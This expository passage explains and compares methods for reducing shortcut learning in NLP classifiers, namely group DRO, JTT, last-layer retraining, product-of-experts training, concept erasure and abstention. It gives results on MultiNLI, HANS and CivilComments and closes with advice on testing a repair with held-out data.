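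According to Ravuru and Srivastava's summary of *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022), the benefit of training on edited data depends on the kind of edit, and the training can introduce new artefacts. For example, if every edit changed the place where something happens, a model could learn to compare places and still ignore numbers or times. Fine-tuning can also overcorrect, as when reward models learned to give lower scores to structured responses that people liked. Ravuru and Srivastava used their own counterfactual edits only for testing.

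### Worst-group accuracy

Repairs during training leave the dataset as it is and change how much each example counts. They are usually meant to raise worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of cue and label that the model handles worst.

MultiNLI examples can be divided into six groups by which of the three labels they have and whether they contain a negation word. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, the smallest group is entailment with negation, with 1,521 of 206,175 training examples, or 0.7%. Models with ordinary training tend to do worst on a different group, neutral pairs with negation, where accuracy in that study was about 65%.

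Group-robust training, or group DRO, goes directly for the worst group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss on group g. In practice, training repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the average loss of each group in the current batch.
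2. Increase the weight of the groups with the highest losses.
3. Update the model using the weighted losses.

If training put all the weight on entailments with negation, each of those 1,521 examples would count about 136 times as much as in ordinary training. The model may then memorise them instead of learning how negation works, and any wrong labels among them would do more damage. Some labels may well be wrong. The researchers read the 20 examples on which a group-robust model was most confident in two of MultiNLI's groups, and 17 had the wrong label. These examples were not a random sample, so they don't give an error rate for the groups.

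Group DRO requires a group label for each example during training, though not afterwards. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) avoids this requirement by training one model normally, then training a second that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, JTT raised BERT's score on HANS by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0. A model gets hard and mislabelled examples wrong as well as those where a shortcut failed, so its errors are an unreliable substitute for knowing the cue.

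### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining, which Ravuru and Srivastava call Deep Feature Reweighting, assumes that a model with a shortcut has also learned the features it needs, but gives them too little weight. The last layer of a classifier turns the model's internal representation of a text into a score for each label. Changing only that layer may therefore be enough:

1. Train the model in the ordinary way, then freeze everything except the last layer.
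2. Build a balanced dataset with the same number of examples for every combination of cue and label.
3. Train a new last layer on the balanced data.

The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, so MultiNLI's six negation groups would provide at most 6 × 1,521 = 9,126 examples. That is enough to train a layer with few parameters, which takes very little compute. Devbunova's paired probe used similar balancing to separate format from context.

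People normally have to label the groups, but in *UNMASK* the code that detects each pattern labels them. For each confirmed pattern in MultiNLI, the code produces six groups, as with negation. The researchers balanced the data for each pattern separately and then combined the results. Balancing for one pattern can upset the balance for another, so it would be worth rerunning the counts on the combined set.

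### Training alongside a model that only knows the cue

Product-of-experts training lets a second, deliberately limited model explain whatever the cue can explain. The main model then has to learn the rest.

1. Train a bias-only model that receives nothing but the cues. In *UNMASK*, its input is a list showing which patterns are present.
2. For each example, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each label, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1.
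3. Train the main model to make this combined prediction correct.
4. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

For example, Román Jaimes found that 93% of the uses of "no one" in SNLI's training data are in contradictions. If the bias-only model has learned this rate and the main model still gives each label a probability of 1/3, the combined probability of contradiction is 0.93.

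With the usual loss, each contradiction example pushes the main model's score for contradiction up by 1 minus the predicted probability of contradiction, and each other example pushes it down by the predicted probability. The table adds up these pushes for 100 hypotheses containing "no one".

| Training | Upward push from 93 contradictions | Downward push from 7 others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93 × 0.67 = 62 | 7 × 0.33 = 2.3 |
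| Product of experts | 93 × 0.07 = 6.5 | 7 × 0.93 = 6.5 |

In ordinary training, the model quickly learns to link the phrase with contradiction. With the product of experts, the updates that would teach the main model this link cancel out, so it can improve only by learning other differences between the 93 and the 7.

The method works only as well as the bias-only model. If that model misses a cue, the main model can still learn it. If the bias-only model also picks up real evidence, such as the meaning of "not", training does less to teach the main model that evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested a version with reweighting, which gives extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

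### The ranking reverses between tasks

*UNMASK* includes one of the few direct comparisons of these methods. The table gives BERT's accuracy, averaged over three training runs. The first column shows accuracy on the worst of MultiNLI's six negation groups. CivilComments has 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities (such as Christian or Black) and two labels (toxic or not). The study did not test plain group DRO, and the closest method it tested, SCER, combines a loss for the worst group with a penalty on the model's internal representations.

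| Method | MultiNLI, worst group | HANS | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1% | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 37.9% | – | 71.8% |
| Retraining the whole model on balanced groups | 68.6% | 56.8% | 67.0% |
| SCER | 73.9% | 59.6% | 67.1% |
| Product of experts | 71.3% | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| Product of experts with reweighting | 73.2% | 65.0% | 64.7% |

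On HANS, the product of experts with reweighting did best, scoring 12.58 points above ordinary training. On CivilComments, it came last among the repairs, while last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%. But last-layer retraining was by far the worst method in the table on MultiNLI's negation groups, so different kinds of score do not fully explain the reversal.

Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer cannot correct the cues in natural language inference because they involve sentence structure and are spread over three labels. In CivilComments, the cues are mostly mentions of identity groups, all linked to the toxic label, and the frozen part of the model already separates the two labels well. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. An auditor with a different task should try at least one method of each kind.

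BERT began close to 50% on HANS, the score that always answering "entailment" would give. After the best repair, it still mislabelled about 81% of the pairs in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it. The reweighted version's 1.2-point lead over the plain one is also well within the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 4 points.

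It is also unclear how much of the gain came from knowing the right cues. When the bias-only model received ten single words chosen by PMI, BERT scored 60.5% on HANS in one run. Single words cannot express the overlap between two sentences, which is what HANS tests, yet they produced about 70% of the improvement that the plain product of experts got with *UNMASK*'s patterns. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the training method. A bias-only model given random patterns would be a useful control.

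On CivilComments, last-layer retraining did about as well with automatic groups as with the hand-labelled groups in earlier work, which reported 70.1%. It reduced average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. The choice of patterns is open to question, though. One matches insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing these lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" more than removing any other pattern did. Ravuru and Srivastava exempt sentiment words because these words are what the task measures, and the same argument applies to insults in a test for toxicity.

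An increase in worst-group accuracy can also mean that the errors have moved to other groups. The product of experts raised accuracy on the worst group in CivilComments by 7 points, but average accuracy over all 16 groups was 77.6%, compared with 77.7% after ordinary training. With the same method, *UNMASK*'s patterns made BERT more accurate than simpler lists of cues did on harmless comments about every identity group, but less accurate on toxic ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether it is worse to delete a harmless comment or to leave up a toxic one.

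### Changing a model after training

When the model can't be retrained, one option is the correction for WildGuard, which subtracts part of the shuffled prompt's score, but it let more harmful prompts through. Another is to erase the directions in the model's activations that carry the cue. *UNMASK* did this with a method called LEACE, which lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points. Erasing patterns such as word overlap also damages information the model needs, because the two are entangled.

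The model can also abstain when its confidence is low, as Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend. This doesn't require knowing the cue, but a model that uses a shortcut tends to be confident even when it is wrong. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* tested abstention on MultiNLI by having BERT answer only the half of the examples it was most confident about. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst. On photographs in which hair colour was linked to gender, abstaining lowered accuracy on the worst group.

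Abstention worked much better on models trained with group-robust methods, where it generally improved results for every group. It is therefore useful alongside a repair, but a poor substitute for it.

### Judging a repair on other data

SCER had the highest score on MultiNLI's negation groups, but it was more than 5 points behind the best method on HANS. SCER's training groups were also defined by negation, so the MultiNLI test measured what SCER was built to improve. Ravuru and Srivastava treat the negation-group scores as secondary for this reason. The worst group also has only 87 examples, so SCER's gain of 11.9 points is about ten more correct answers per run.

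A model can improve on the groups used to repair it and still rely on the shortcut. If the groups are defined by a list containing "no" and "never", the model may learn to handle those words but still treat "neither" as a sign of contradiction. The examples in the groups may also share other features, which the model can learn instead. Testing on new data from a different source reveals these failures.

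HANS is a better test because its sentences come from a different source, but it is not fully independent. Three of the nine patterns used to repair BERT measure word overlap, the cue that HANS was designed around. A higher HANS score can therefore show that the repair of that cue carries over to new sentences, but it does not establish that the model has become better at inference in general. On ANLI, whose writers set out to fool strong models, BERT scored 23% to 30% after product-of-experts training, below the one-third expected from random guessing.

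The CivilComments test is more independent in one respect, because people labelled the identities while code selected the training groups. But six of the ten patterns contain words for the same identities. None of the ten contains the labels "male" or "female", so separate results for comments about men and women would show whether the repair extends to groups it did not target.

Repeating the counterfactual test is not enough either, because a model that has become less certain about everything will also react less when a cue is removed. Last-layer retraining reduced BERT's average reaction to the removal of MultiNLI's cues by 62%, but it also lowered accuracy on the worst negation group from 62.1% to 37.9%.

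The auditor should therefore set aside some tests before choosing a repair:

- An ordinary test set, to measure what the repair costs.
- A challenge set for the same cue, by different writers and preferably with words that are not on the auditor's list.
- Examples with a known cue that the repair did not target, to see whether the model has switched to another shortcut.
- A sample from the texts the classifier will meet in use, with labels from people who do not know which cue is under repair.

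The groups used in the repair are still useful for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. They can't then also serve as the test, so the final score has to come from data that played no part in those choices.
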